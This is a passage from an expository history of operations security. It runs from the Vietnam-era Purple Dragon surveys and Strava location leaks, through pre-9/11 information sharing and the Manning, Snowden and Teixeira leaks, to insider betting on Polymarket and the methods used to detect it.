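In April 1967, after the military had changed its procedures, the enemy stations warned of only 5% of B-52 strikes, and the average notice had fallen from eight and a half hours to less than 30 minutes. Censors have removed most details of these changes from the published history. The history also gives the starting figure of 34% for the whole of 1966 in one place and for December alone in another.

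More seriously, the figures cover only two broadcasting stations. The enemy could have been passing warnings by other routes, and it certainly had other sources. Before each strike, the Americans broadcast a "Heavy Artillery" warning with the target's coordinates and the time of the attack, to keep friendly aircraft away. Listeners knew what the warnings meant, and NSA concludes that they gave the enemy 10 to 30 minutes' notice of almost every B-52 strike. The 5% of strikes that the two stations announced must therefore be far below the share the enemy knew about. Purple Dragon's main achievement was probably to shorten the warning, which would still have saved some strikes from hitting an empty camp.

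For Rolling Thunder, the campaign that had alarmed Wheeler, the team recommended no major changes beyond those it had already made. North Vietnamese radar would detect the approaching aircraft anyway, and changing the tankers' radio procedures would have complicated refuelling without shortening the warning much. The Morse warnings continued until the campaign ended in 1968.

Later surveys covered amphibious landings, river patrols and ground operations. Security usually improved afterwards, and intercepted warnings became less frequent, but NSA found that the gains were "almost invariably only temporary". An enemy that lost one source would look until it found another. At Christmas 1969, American soldiers captured most of an enemy listening unit near Saigon, along with about 2,000 documents. American estimates of the number of people doing such work in South Vietnam rose from no more than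 300 before the capture to 4,000 or 5,000 after it. These listeners could work out a complete new set of American call signs and frequencies in as little as six hours.

### The five steps

The Purple Dragon team coined the term "operations security", according to *Origin of OPSEC*. *National Security Decision Directive Number 298*, which President Reagan signed in 1988, divides the process into five steps: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks and apply countermeasures. The following example applies these steps to an imaginary B-52 mission from Guam that will bomb a Viet Cong camp at 18:00.

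The critical information is what the enemy would need to escape, mainly the location of the camp and the time of the strike. The presence of B-52s on Guam is not critical, since the crew of any passing boat can see them. If planners listed everything as critical, they could not decide what to protect first. Critical information is often unclassified. The DoD's *Operations Security* guidance treats lists of critical information as sensitive, presumably because an adversary could use them to learn what an organisation most wants to hide.

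In the threat analysis, planners identify who wants this information and how they could collect it. Here the enemy has radio listeners in South Vietnam, access to air traffic notices and help from a trawler off Guam. It may also have agents at the bases. The 1969 capture showed that planners' estimates at this step can be off by a factor of more than ten.

The planners find the vulnerabilities by going through the day in order and checking whether the enemy has a way to notice each act. The times here are invented, but they fit the flight times and warnings above.

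| Time | Routine act | Who could notice | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Controllers publish an airspace notice | Anyone who receives the notices | Route and approximate time |
| 11:30 | The bombers take off | The trawler's crew | Number of aircraft and approximate time |
| 17:40 | A radio warning clears the target area | Listeners near the camp | Exact target and time |

The risk depends on how often the enemy picks up a sign and how much harm that does. Suppose the camp hears about the airspace notice before 30% of strikes and can then evacuate four times out of five. On its own, the notice would save the camp from 24% of strikes. In the same example, the radio warning reaches the camp before 90% of strikes, but the camp can fully evacuate only one time in five, so the warning alone would save it from 18%. The radio warning gives away more information and gets through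 more often, but the notice does more damage because it comes earlier.

The planners must also consider the drawbacks of a countermeasure. Delaying the notice would inconvenience air traffic controllers. Dropping the radio warning could put friendly aircraft underneath falling bombs. They could reasonably delay the notice and keep the radio warning, at least until someone found a safer way to clear the area.

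### Choosing a countermeasure

The planners could hide the notice, publish one every day, publish false ones or change when it appears. To compare these options, suppose B-52s bomb the district on 5% of days, and a notice for the nearby air corridor appears on 90% of those days and 10% of other days. Seeing a notice then multiplies the odds of a strike by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19, which raises the probability from 5% to 32%.

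Hiding the notice means telling the controllers about the route over a secure line and publishing nothing. Since notices are rare on ordinary days, the absence of one raises the observer's estimate of the probability of a strike only from 5% to about 5.5%. The drawback is that other pilots do not know about the bombers either.

Now suppose the corridor is busy, and notices appear on 90% of ordinary days. If the planners suppress every notice before a strike, a day without one is ten times as likely when a strike is coming (100% against 10%). The missing notice raises the probability of a strike to 34%, slightly more than the original notice did. Hiding a sign therefore works well only if people rarely expect to see it.

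The Morse link with the Chinese forces had this problem too, because its silence during the bombing halt confirmed what the messages were for. American aircraft carriers off the coast reported their positions at 07:00 every day, so a carrier that stopped reporting before an operation would have stood out. People can also notice the security measures themselves. Before the British marched on Concord in April 1775, General Thomas Gage sent patrols to stop messengers on the roads out of Boston. The townspeople had already noticed him gathering boats and taking his best troops off their normal duties, and the patrols gave them another reason to expect a march.

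Making the sign constant avoids this difficulty. If controllers reserve the corridor every day, an observer cannot use the notice to tell when bombers will fly. Some signs are easy to keep constant. A headquarters worried about the Pentagon pizza index, which treats late food orders as a sign of a crisis, could order the same number of pizzas every night. Reserving airspace every day is more disruptive, because other traffic must go round the corridor even on the 95% of days when no bombers use it.

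Publishing some false notices is less burdensome. If they raise the share of ordinary days with a notice from 10% to 45%, a notice only doubles the odds of a strike, and the probability of a strike after one is below 10%. But a false notice will not fool an observer who also watches the runway and sees nothing take off. The deception before Normandy combined several kinds of false evidence for a similar reason. Friendly pilots may also learn to ignore the notices if too many are false.

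Changing the timing can mean publishing the notice later. The observer is then just as confident that a strike is coming but has less time to act, which is roughly what happened with the warnings of B-52 strikes in 1967. It can also mean breaking a pattern. Near the Korean border, the Americans flew in South Korean troops once a week to catch infiltrators, alternating between Wednesdays and Thursdays, and always withdrew the troops after 24 hours. An infiltrator who knew the pattern could cross safely on the other days. If the same number of patrols had gone out on random days, an infiltrator would have had about a one-in-seven chance of meeting one on each crossing. Randomizing the timing is easy when the schedule exists only out of habit, but harder when it depends on tides, daylight or crew rest.

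### From Vietnam to national policy

Before the war ended, the Joint Chiefs made operations security programmes mandatory for American commands everywhere. Many of the programmes outside Vietnam deteriorated. Survey teams at war games often had no particular enemy in mind, so they listed possible security lapses without analysing whether an enemy could exploit them or would want to. NSA started a national training course in 1983, and the 1988 directive required a formal programme at every department and agency with sensitive national security work.

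Its successor, National Security Presidential Memorandum 28 (NSPM 28), extends the requirement to all executive branch agencies, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's memo *National Security Council Interagency Policy Committee (IPC) OPSEC Requirements* (2022). The centre also houses the office that oversees these programmes. Under ODNI's *NSPM 28 Requirements*, an agency must carry out that office's recommendations or challenge them in writing within 60 days. The Department of Defense tells staff to ask their operations security office for a copy of NSPM 28 itself.

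The wider requirement makes sense, because a civilian agency's travel bookings or purchases can reveal a military plan. But it came with little money. Federal News Network's *Agencies are on the hook to increase ‘operations security’ training, education* reports that agencies often pay for the work out of other security budgets. An official at the centre told the network that classifying more information was not the solution, because it makes the agencies' own work harder. Classification would also do little to hide signs that outsiders can see.

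### Runners and their watches

Fitness trackers are a hard problem for operations security because the person revealing the indicator is usually off duty and thinking about exercise. In late 2017 Strava, an app for recording and sharing runs and bike rides, published a world map of its users' activity. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map showed the outlines of military bases. Meyer (2018), in *Fortune*, quoted a statement from Strava that the map combined over a billion activities anonymously and excluded any that users had marked private.

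Removing the names did not help, because the secret was where people ran. An observer can learn nothing from a jogging loop in London, where thousands of people run. In a remote part of Afghanistan or Syria, where few local people used Strava, a bright rectangle in the desert was strong evidence of a foreign base.

That August the US Department of Defense banned its personnel from using location features in operational areas, even on their own devices. Exposures continued in other countries and among Americans the ban did not cover. In 2024 the French newspaper *Le Monde* found that bodyguards' Strava accounts had revealed the movements of several leaders (Corbet, 2024, *Biden, Trump, Harris and other leaders’ confidential movements given away*, Associated Press). Guards often reach a hotel before the person they are protecting, so an attacker could use a guard's run to learn in advance where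 that person will stay.

On 13 March 2026 a French naval officer ran about seven kilometres round the deck of a ship and posted the run publicly. *Le Monde* used the post to locate the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* and its escorts near Cyprus, about 100 km off the Turkish coast, and confirmed the position with a satellite photograph, according to The Maritime Executive. Reports differ on whether he was on the carrier, but that makes little difference to locating the group.

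A carrier group is too large to hide from satellites for long, and the French deployment was no secret. The run was useful for showing where to point a satellite's camera, but only briefly, because a ship travelling at 20 knots can be more than 200 km away after six hours. An attacker would have had to see the post quickly, or find an officer who posted a run every morning.

Bans have not ended these exposures, partly because watches are easy to overlook. At Île Longue, the base for France's nuclear-armed submarines, sailors' smartwatches got past the facial scanners and phone checks at the entrance, according to the5krunner's *Strava* (2026), a post on a running-technology blog. A watch can record a run without a phone nearby and upload it later. Privacy settings do not fully protect users either. In an Israeli case, someone invented running routes inside secret bases and used Strava's rankings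 for those routes to identify about 100 people, including some with private accounts.

A larger crew also makes a leak more likely. If each of 2,000 people on a ship has a one-in-1,000 chance of posting a public run during a deployment, the chance that at least one of them does is 86%. Training can lower each person's risk, but that risk would have to fall to about one in 40,000 to reduce the ship's risk to 5%. Checking the crew's public accounts before departure would probably help more than another general reminder.

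Even if crews obeyed the rules perfectly at sea, their absence would still be visible. The runs from Île Longue revealed when submarines went on patrol, presumably in part because men who normally exercised on the base stopped posting for weeks. The French Navy called this a problem but not a major risk, which seems fair, since a gap in a sailor's log shows that he has left but not where he is. To remove that clue, crews would have to keep their runs private all year, so that nothing visible changed when they sailed.

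## The September 11 attacks and the leaked cables of 2010

The armed services showed the Purple Dragon teams everything they needed to find the military's leaks, but FBI agents investigating al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist organisation, had no such help. On 11 September 2001, 19 al Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had lived openly in San Diego. Both were on the plane that crashed into the Pentagon, according to the Joint Inquiry Staff, which investigated the attacks for Congress.

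The CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad, had learned by March 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, held a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which looks for terrorists at home, learned this only in late August 2001. After the attacks the government pressed its agencies to share much more, and by 2010 a junior soldier in Iraq, Chelsea Manning, could copy a quarter of a million diplomatic cables at her desk.

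### What the CIA knew

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East and learned that three men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem were planning to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, found that the NSA's own database held enough to identify Nawaf as Hazmi. But the NSA's analysts waited for other agencies to request such research, and none did, out of habit rather than because any rule prevented it. With the full name, the State Department could have found that Hazmi had a US visa.

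Mihdhar reached Kuala Lumpur on 5 January 2000, and CIA headquarters received a copy of his passport with the visa in it. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit learned of this and, at about 9:30 that morning, began drafting a report to FBI headquarters and the New York field office. The draft included the visa details and listed New York as Mihdhar's intended destination. At about four in the afternoon, a CIA desk officer, instructed by the unit's deputy chief, added a note to hold off on sending it for now.

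About three hours later, the same desk officer wrote in a cable to CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that they had. A CIA officer did brief two FBI officials on Mihdhar's movements in Malaysia, but his detailed record of the briefings does not mention the visa.

In mid-January the FBI agent asked whether his report was "a no go". Investigators found no reply, and everyone they interviewed claimed not to remember the report. CBS News noted that Mihdhar and Hazmi were in Los Angeles ten days after he wrote the report.

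This barrier worked like a compartment, since the agent could read the CIA's cables but could not forward them to his own agency without permission. Two other FBI employees on loan to the unit also opened his draft, so three people from the FBI had seen the information, but the FBI still could not act on it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) lists impediments to sharing, including the use of such loaned staff and poor procedures for recording what the CIA passed on.

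The cable reporting Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles arrived at the CIA in March 2000. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened it, but none acted on it. The officer who had followed the case had moved on to other work. Wider access would not have helped, since the people who most needed the cable already had it.

A stronger clue appeared in January 2001, when the CIA and FBI were both investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, which had killed 17 American sailors in Yemen. An informant they shared was 90% certain that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. That connected Mihdhar to the attack. But the informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer who interviewed him usually did not translate for his FBI colleague. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI could not read, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*,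 another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report.

On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst showed some of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the agents on the *Cole* case in New York. They asked why the men were being followed and photographed. She had found NSA reports that partly answered their questions, but the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

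### The wall

On 21 August an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, who was going through the old cables in her free time, found the one about Hazmi's flight. Within three days both men were on the State Department's watchlist. FBI headquarters asked the New York office to find Mihdhar but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days. When an agent on the *Cole* case wanted to join the search, a headquarters analyst told him he could not and had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied that "someday someone will die". The search went to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and who sent a request for help to Los Angeles on 11 September.

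The analyst was relying on what the FBI called "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a special court can approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the country. Other courts had interpreted the law to require that the surveillance be primarily for intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. In 1995 the Attorney General issued procedures for passing material from this surveillance to prosecutors.

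Those procedures did not cover sharing between FBI agents. But the Justice Department office that handled surveillance applications took control of what could be shared, and the FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers. The 9/11 Commission found that agents came to believe they could not give criminal investigators any intelligence at all.

In August 2001 the *Cole* agent could lawfully have joined the search, because Mihdhar was relevant to a criminal case that was already open. The NSA had also approved sharing its information with the agent. The legal barrier was therefore mostly a misunderstanding of the law. The warning on the NSA reports was a real restriction, but someone could have had it removed by asking, and in June nobody had asked.

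### The case for sharing more

The 9/11 Commission blamed a system that required people to show a need to know before they received information. Such a system assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a fact, a flaw Groves's critics had also found in the Manhattan Project. It also assumes that the risk of disclosure outweighs the benefit of wider sharing. Officials risked prosecution or the loss of their jobs for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. The Commission wanted agencies to replace this culture with one of "need to share".

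It proposed that agencies first write each report in its most shareable form, separating the facts from the sources and methods behind them. Analysts in any agency could search these reports and request further details, which the network would grant or refuse according to set rules. The network would also record each request so that security staff could see who had read what.

The Commission cited the weeks around the millennium as an example of sharing that worked, when information about terrorism flowed freely and local police and airports received warnings they normally never saw. Two events weaken this evidence. A customs inspector caught Ahmed Ressam with a car full of explosives in December 1999, before most of the publicity, which his arrest helped to cause. The report on Mihdhar's visa stalled on 5 January 2000, in the middle of the same period.

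It is also doubtful that sharing would have prevented the attacks. The Commission thought that watchlisting the two men would probably not have been enough by itself, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to enter the country. Even a well-staffed search that began on 23 August would have needed luck to find them in 19 days. Still, the Commission rejected the claim that the FBI could only have followed them onto the planes. The FBI could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and detaining them might have derailed the plot.

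Ali Soufan, an FBI agent on the *Cole* case, was more confident. In his memoir, which the blog post *The CIA holding out on the FBI before 9/11* (2019) quotes, he argued that with the CIA's information the FBI would at least have kept Mihdhar out and arrested Hazmi. He knew the case well, but the CIA had withheld information from him, and he was writing when everyone knew which names mattered. In the summer of 2001 those names were among a great many other warnings. The FBI's head of counterterrorism said he had two analysts looking at threats from bin Laden and wished he had 500.

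Some information reached the right office and still had no effect. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent headquarters a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The managers he addressed it to did not see it until after the attacks. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI lacked an effective analytical programme, a problem that more access to CIA cables would not have solved.

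Suppose that if the FBI had been told about the visa in January 2000, it would have had a 60% chance of finding the two men, and that finding them would have had a 30% chance of stopping the attacks. Sharing the information would then have had an 18% chance of preventing the attacks. These numbers are guesses, but even a much lower chance would have justified sending the agent's report, which was already written and addressed to a handful of people. The failure to send it is good evidence that agencies should pass on a fact when someone already knows who needs it. The NSA's unused record of Hazmi's name is better evidence for databases that other agencies can search, because in that case nobody knew what to send.

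### A quarter of a million cables

In the years after the attacks, the State Department put many cables into a searchable database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. Users reached it through SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information classified up to Secret. Embassy staff added a cable by giving it a distribution tag. Estimates of the number of people who could use the network ranged from about 500,000 to three million. At the low rate of disclosure Grimes calculated, 500,000 people would produce about two disclosures a year, with an 86% chance of at least one.

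Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. In the spring of 2010 she copied 251,287 cables from the database and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. She had also given it hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Using the database was part of her job, and her superiors had encouraged analysts to consult it. But she worked on militias in Iraq, and the database also gave her access to unrelated cables, such as the first one WikiLeaks published, which was about Iceland's dispute with Britain over a failed bank.

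An access list that limited analysts to cables about their own region would have kept most of the collection from Chelsea Manning, but it would also have prevented the unexpected discoveries that wider sharing was meant to allow. An alert on bulk downloading would have been a better control. Manning used an automatic program to download the cables over about two weeks, at an average of some 18,000 a day. Hardly anyone could read even 200 a day, so an alarm set at 1,000 would have caught her on the first day while almost never bothering an honest analyst.

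No alarm went off when Manning copied the cables. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, told the Senate in March 2011 that his department had relied on other agencies to control their own users. Manning could run an unapproved program on her computer and write files to a disc, which she carried out of the building. The government caught her only because she confided in a hacker, Adrian Lamo, who reported her. The 9/11 Commission had recommended combining searchable databases with monitoring, but Manning's superiors gave her the databases without effective monitoring.

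The State Department took its database of cables off SIPRNet in November 2010, so soldiers who used the cables for their work also lost access. The Defense Department disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of the network's computers. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats. Standards issued in 2012 required agencies to monitor users' activity on those networks.

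The harm was probably smaller than officials first feared. Defense Secretary Robert Gates called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest". But he said this two days after the first large release, before the whole collection appeared in September 2011 with the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence.

### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden, whose 2013 leak Grimes used in his estimate, was harder to guard against because he was a systems administrator. He worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he needed to move and maintain files but not to read them. Access lists do little to stop an administrator, who may be able to change them. Bulk copying also may not look suspicious when copying is part of the job.

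Compartments can also fail because people help their colleagues. Three months before Snowden's leak, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS, 2013) warned that spies inside the government nearly always got round need-to-know rules, often by exploiting their colleagues' trust. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst responsible for the United States and the Caribbean, easily obtained documents on the Middle East, which he sold to Israel. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the FBI, bullied people into giving him access. According to a 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a colleague of Snowden's typed his password on Snowden's computer, which captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

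A House Intelligence Committee review in 2016 concluded that Edward Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Snowden and some journalists who worked with him dispute this account. The best controls against an administrator are a second person who must approve large transfers and a log that the administrator cannot edit. The NSA promised changes of this kind after the leak, but the Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency had not effectively reduced its number of privileged users or fully installed the technology to oversee them.

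Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. According to the Air Force inspector general's report of December 2023, his supervisors themselves saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. The next month they told him to stop reading about subjects outside his duties. In January 2023 someone saw him doing it again.

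The Marine Corps tells its people to report any colleague who repeatedly breaks the need-to-know rule to the security office. Teixeira's supervisors mostly kept the matter within the unit, some because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that reporting him properly could have ended the leaks several months earlier. The base also had no way to monitor what people printed, and technicians sometimes worked alone at night.

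Prosecutors later used logs to show that in July 2022 Jack Teixeira had searched an intelligence system for the names of American mass shootings. An alert based on the number of documents might have missed him, because he took far fewer than Manning or Snowden. An alert that compared his searches with his job would have been more likely to catch him, because a network technician has no reason to look up a shooting in Las Vegas.

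Teixeira's unit had invited technicians to intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The briefings gave them more secret detail than they needed for that, whereas Feynman had told his soldiers at Los Alamos only about the project they were working on. According to the inspector general, the briefings made it harder for colleagues to question anyone's need to know.

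### Too many secrets

Classifying too much makes both kinds of failure more likely, because useful warnings stay in compartments and more people need clearances to do ordinary work. After the August 1998 missile strikes on al Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, planning papers about the group arrived at the Pentagon in a red ziplock package that many generals and admirals were not cleared to open. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified.

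That is one reader's impression, and over-classification is hard to measure properly because a reviewer has to judge what an adversary could have done with each document. But people who run the system agree that the problem is serious. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in classification were damaging national security by slowing the sharing of information. The incentives the Commission complained about still explain much of this, since an official who marks a harmless paper Secret suffers almost none of the resulting harm.

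Of the 251,287 cables Manning leaked from a secret network, more than half (133,887) were unclassified, though diplomats had not meant them for publication. Diplomats had marked another 101,748 Confidential and 15,652 Secret. A system that treated all of them alike could not give the Secret cables much extra protection. If the department had put only the Secret cables under tighter control, it would have had 6% as many to watch.

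The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that about 5.1 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2013, a few months after Snowden's leak, and about 4.2 million in October 2019. Reducing the number of clearances much further would require agencies to classify less, because a clerk who handles routine papers marked Secret needs a clearance.

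## Bets placed before secret military operations, 2024–2026

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all took documents, but a soldier who bets on a secret operation can move a price that anyone can see without taking anything or speaking to anyone. Most of the known suspicious bets have been on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, including air strikes and the fall of governments. Polymarket records every trade on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows the address of each account, or "wallet", but not its owner's name.

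### How a bet becomes a public price

A Polymarket contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it does not. A price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10%. Someone who knows the event is coming can spend 10 cents on a contract that will almost certainly pay a dollar, and has a reason to keep buying until the price is close to a dollar.

His purchases push the price up because they use up the cheapest offers. Suppose other traders are offering 2,000 shares at 7 cents, 3,000 at 8 cents and 5,000 at 10 cents. He can buy all 10,000 for $880, and the next buyer will then have to pay more than 10 cents a share.

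Sellers also raise their prices because any buyer may know something they do not. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom described this in 1985, and Nechepurenko (2026) draws on their idea in *ForesightFlow* to design a detector of informed bets. Suppose one trader in ten knows whether a raid is coming and the rest buy or sell at random. If the raid is coming, 55% of orders will be purchases, and if not, 45% will be. By Bayes' rule, each purchase multiplies the odds of a raid by 55/45, or about 1.22. A seller who thought the raid 10% likely should therefore ask 12 cents after one purchase and 45 cents after ten in a row.

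Ten purchases by one person are much weaker evidence than ten by different people. The ledger shows which purchases came from the same wallet, but one person can own several wallets.

Alchian had to work out the connection between a lithium company's shares and a bomb. A Polymarket contract is easier to interpret because it specifies the event and a deadline.

### The charges against Gannon Van Dyke

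Early on 3 January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas. In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the Army's Special Forces, with betting on the raid. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market* accuses him of using classified information about the raid's timing to make more than $400,000.

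Prosecutors allege that the soldier helped plan the operation from about 8 December and helped carry it out. Between 27 December and the evening of 2 January, he placed 13 bets worth about $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). The contracts, listed in Roberts's *Feds charge U.S. Army soldier who made $400,000 from Polymarket bets* (2026), covered American forces entering Venezuela, an invasion, Maduro leaving power and President Trump invoking war powers, all by 31 January.

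By these figures, he paid about 7.5 cents for each dollar he received (33,034 ÷ 442,915), or less for the winning shares if some of his bets lost. So while he was buying, other traders were still pricing the events as very unlikely.

After journalists reported unusual bets on Maduro, Van Dyke allegedly tried to hide his identity. On 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account, claiming he had lost access to the linked email address, according to JURIST's *US soldier pleads not guilty to using classified intel on Venezuela*. Polymarket says it identified the trader itself and referred him to the Justice Department.

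He faces five counts. The most serious, wire fraud, carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has also sued him. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* reports that this was the commission's first insider-trading case over event contracts and its first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule". The rule, named after a star of the film *Trading Places*, bans trading commodities on misappropriated government secrets. The commission wants him to give up the money, pay penalties and accept a permanent injunction, according to ReadWrite's *US soldier challenges CFTC Polymarket lawsuit*.

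Van Dyke pleaded not guilty in April. His lawyers argue that the contracts were not "swaps", the kind of derivative that the commodities charges require. A swap must depend on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence, and they say a president's fall is not such an event. The government replies that an owner of Venezuelan bonds could have used the same contracts as insurance.

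Judge Margaret Garnett refused in October to dismiss the charges and left the dispute over swaps for trial. But according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), she decided that the Army's confidential plans could count as property under the wire fraud law because they were valuable to the military.

Just before the trial, his lawyers also questioned whether the government could prove any link to New York, where it had brought the case. WSB Radio's *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) quotes their letter. As of 3 December 2026, the trial was due to begin on 7 December.

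Van Dyke's lawyers also plan to argue that his bets disclosed no classified information, which he had signed agreements never to reveal by "writing, words, conduct, or otherwise". A bet may be an indicator of a secret even though it does not state a fact the way a leaked document does. How much his bets revealed depends on whether anyone could have distinguished them from a gambler's guesses.

Prosecutors also expect him to argue that such trading was "common" among military personnel, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. Garnett said that other soldiers' conduct was irrelevant unless he knew of it and someone had told him it was legal. If such trading was common, that might help him a little in court, but it would be a much bigger problem for the Army than one dishonest sergeant.

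### Searching the ledger for insiders

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), Joshua Mitts of Columbia Law School and Moran Ofir of the University of Haifa looked for insiders across more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet and a market on the bet's size compared with other people's, its size compared with the wallet's usual bets, its profit, its timing before the event, and how one-sided the wallet's betting was. They flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time. That win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what they found when they shuffled the data to simulate chance.

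They estimate that the flagged traders made $143 million. But profit is one of the five signals used to flag traders, so the screen favours winners, and the comparison with chance is fair only if the shuffled bets went through the same selection. The total averages only about $680 per combination, which is not much for betraying a secret. Some of the flagged traders are very likely insiders, but most are probably ordinary people who did well. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts himself calls the scope of the problem "open for debate".

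Gómez-Cram and colleagues searched the 2023–2025 trading history of 1.72 million accounts for those that won too consistently to be lucky. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their test. For each account, they kept the events, amounts, prices and times of its bets but randomized the side it took in each event. They did this 10,000 times and called the account skilled if fewer than 5% of the random versions made as much money as the real one.

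About 3% of accounts passed the test for skill. Of the accounts that looked skilled in one part of the data, 44% also looked skilled in the rest, compared with roughly 10% in studies of mutual fund managers. Luck cannot easily explain that difference, but inside information is only one of the other possible explanations, since someone very good at judging basketball odds would also pass.

The test also cannot catch someone like Van Dyke. An account that bet on a single event would match its real profit in half of the random versions, however large its bet. Even an account with equal-sized wins would need at least five events to bring that share below 5%, because 1/2⁵ is about 3%, and the researchers required ten events.

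They therefore used a separate screen for new accounts that bet heavily on one event and then became inactive, and it flagged 1,950 accounts. One of them made exactly the profit that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke. However, flagging that account was not a difficult test of the screen, because journalists had been writing about the Maduro bets since January. Nobody has measured how many of the 1,950 are innocent.

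### The 97% win rate

The figure that attracted the most attention came from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, in August 2026. The group found that 152 wallets had won an average of 97.2% of their bets on military markets and made $8 million, according to a Reuters report cited in Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026). It counted only "longshots", bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that the 152 were among 556 wallets the group called "Orcas", because killer whales hunt selectively.

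However, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* states openly that a wallet had to win more than 75% of its longshots to count as an Orca. Suppose that 1,000 gamblers each make one longshot bet and that 14% of them win, the usual rate across Polymarket. An investigator who keeps only wallets with a success rate above 75% will find 140 wallets with perfect records, even if none of their owners had inside information. So the 97.2% is very weak evidence of insider trading by itself. The group acknowledges that luck may explain some of the pattern and that not every insider would fit its profile.

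The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's earlier paper, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, provides better evidence. It reports that more than half of all longshot bets on military markets win. These bets were not selected for having won, and at fair prices no more than 35% should have. But many of them depended on the same few events, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

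The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* also compares markets whose outcomes a small group decides, such as whether a government will launch a strike, with markets on elections and other public outcomes. In the small-group markets, 18% of wallets had a success rate of at least 90% on longshots, compared with 11% in the others. Lucky winners appear in both, so the seven-point difference is a more useful sign of inside knowledge than either figure alone, though expertise could explain part of it.

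### The Information Leakage Score

The methods above look for suspicious people. Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score instead measures how far a contract's price had moved towards its final value before the public learned the news:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price).

The final value is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 means the price had not moved by the time of the news, a score of 1 means it had already reached the final value, and a negative score means it had moved away from that value.

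Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, tried to score 18 contracts on the conflict between the United States and Iran, and succeeded with one, on whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. The contract opened at 25 cents and stood at 33.5 cents just before 3 April, when special forces entered the country. It eventually paid out $1, so the score was (0.335 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.113. This means that about 11% of the rise came before the forces entered, though none of it in the last two hours before they did.

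Even that small figure is hard to interpret. After the operation, traders decided it did not meet the contract's terms, and the price dropped almost to zero before Polymarket's settlement process ruled that it did. Someone who knew every detail of the mission could have panicked and sold at a loss.

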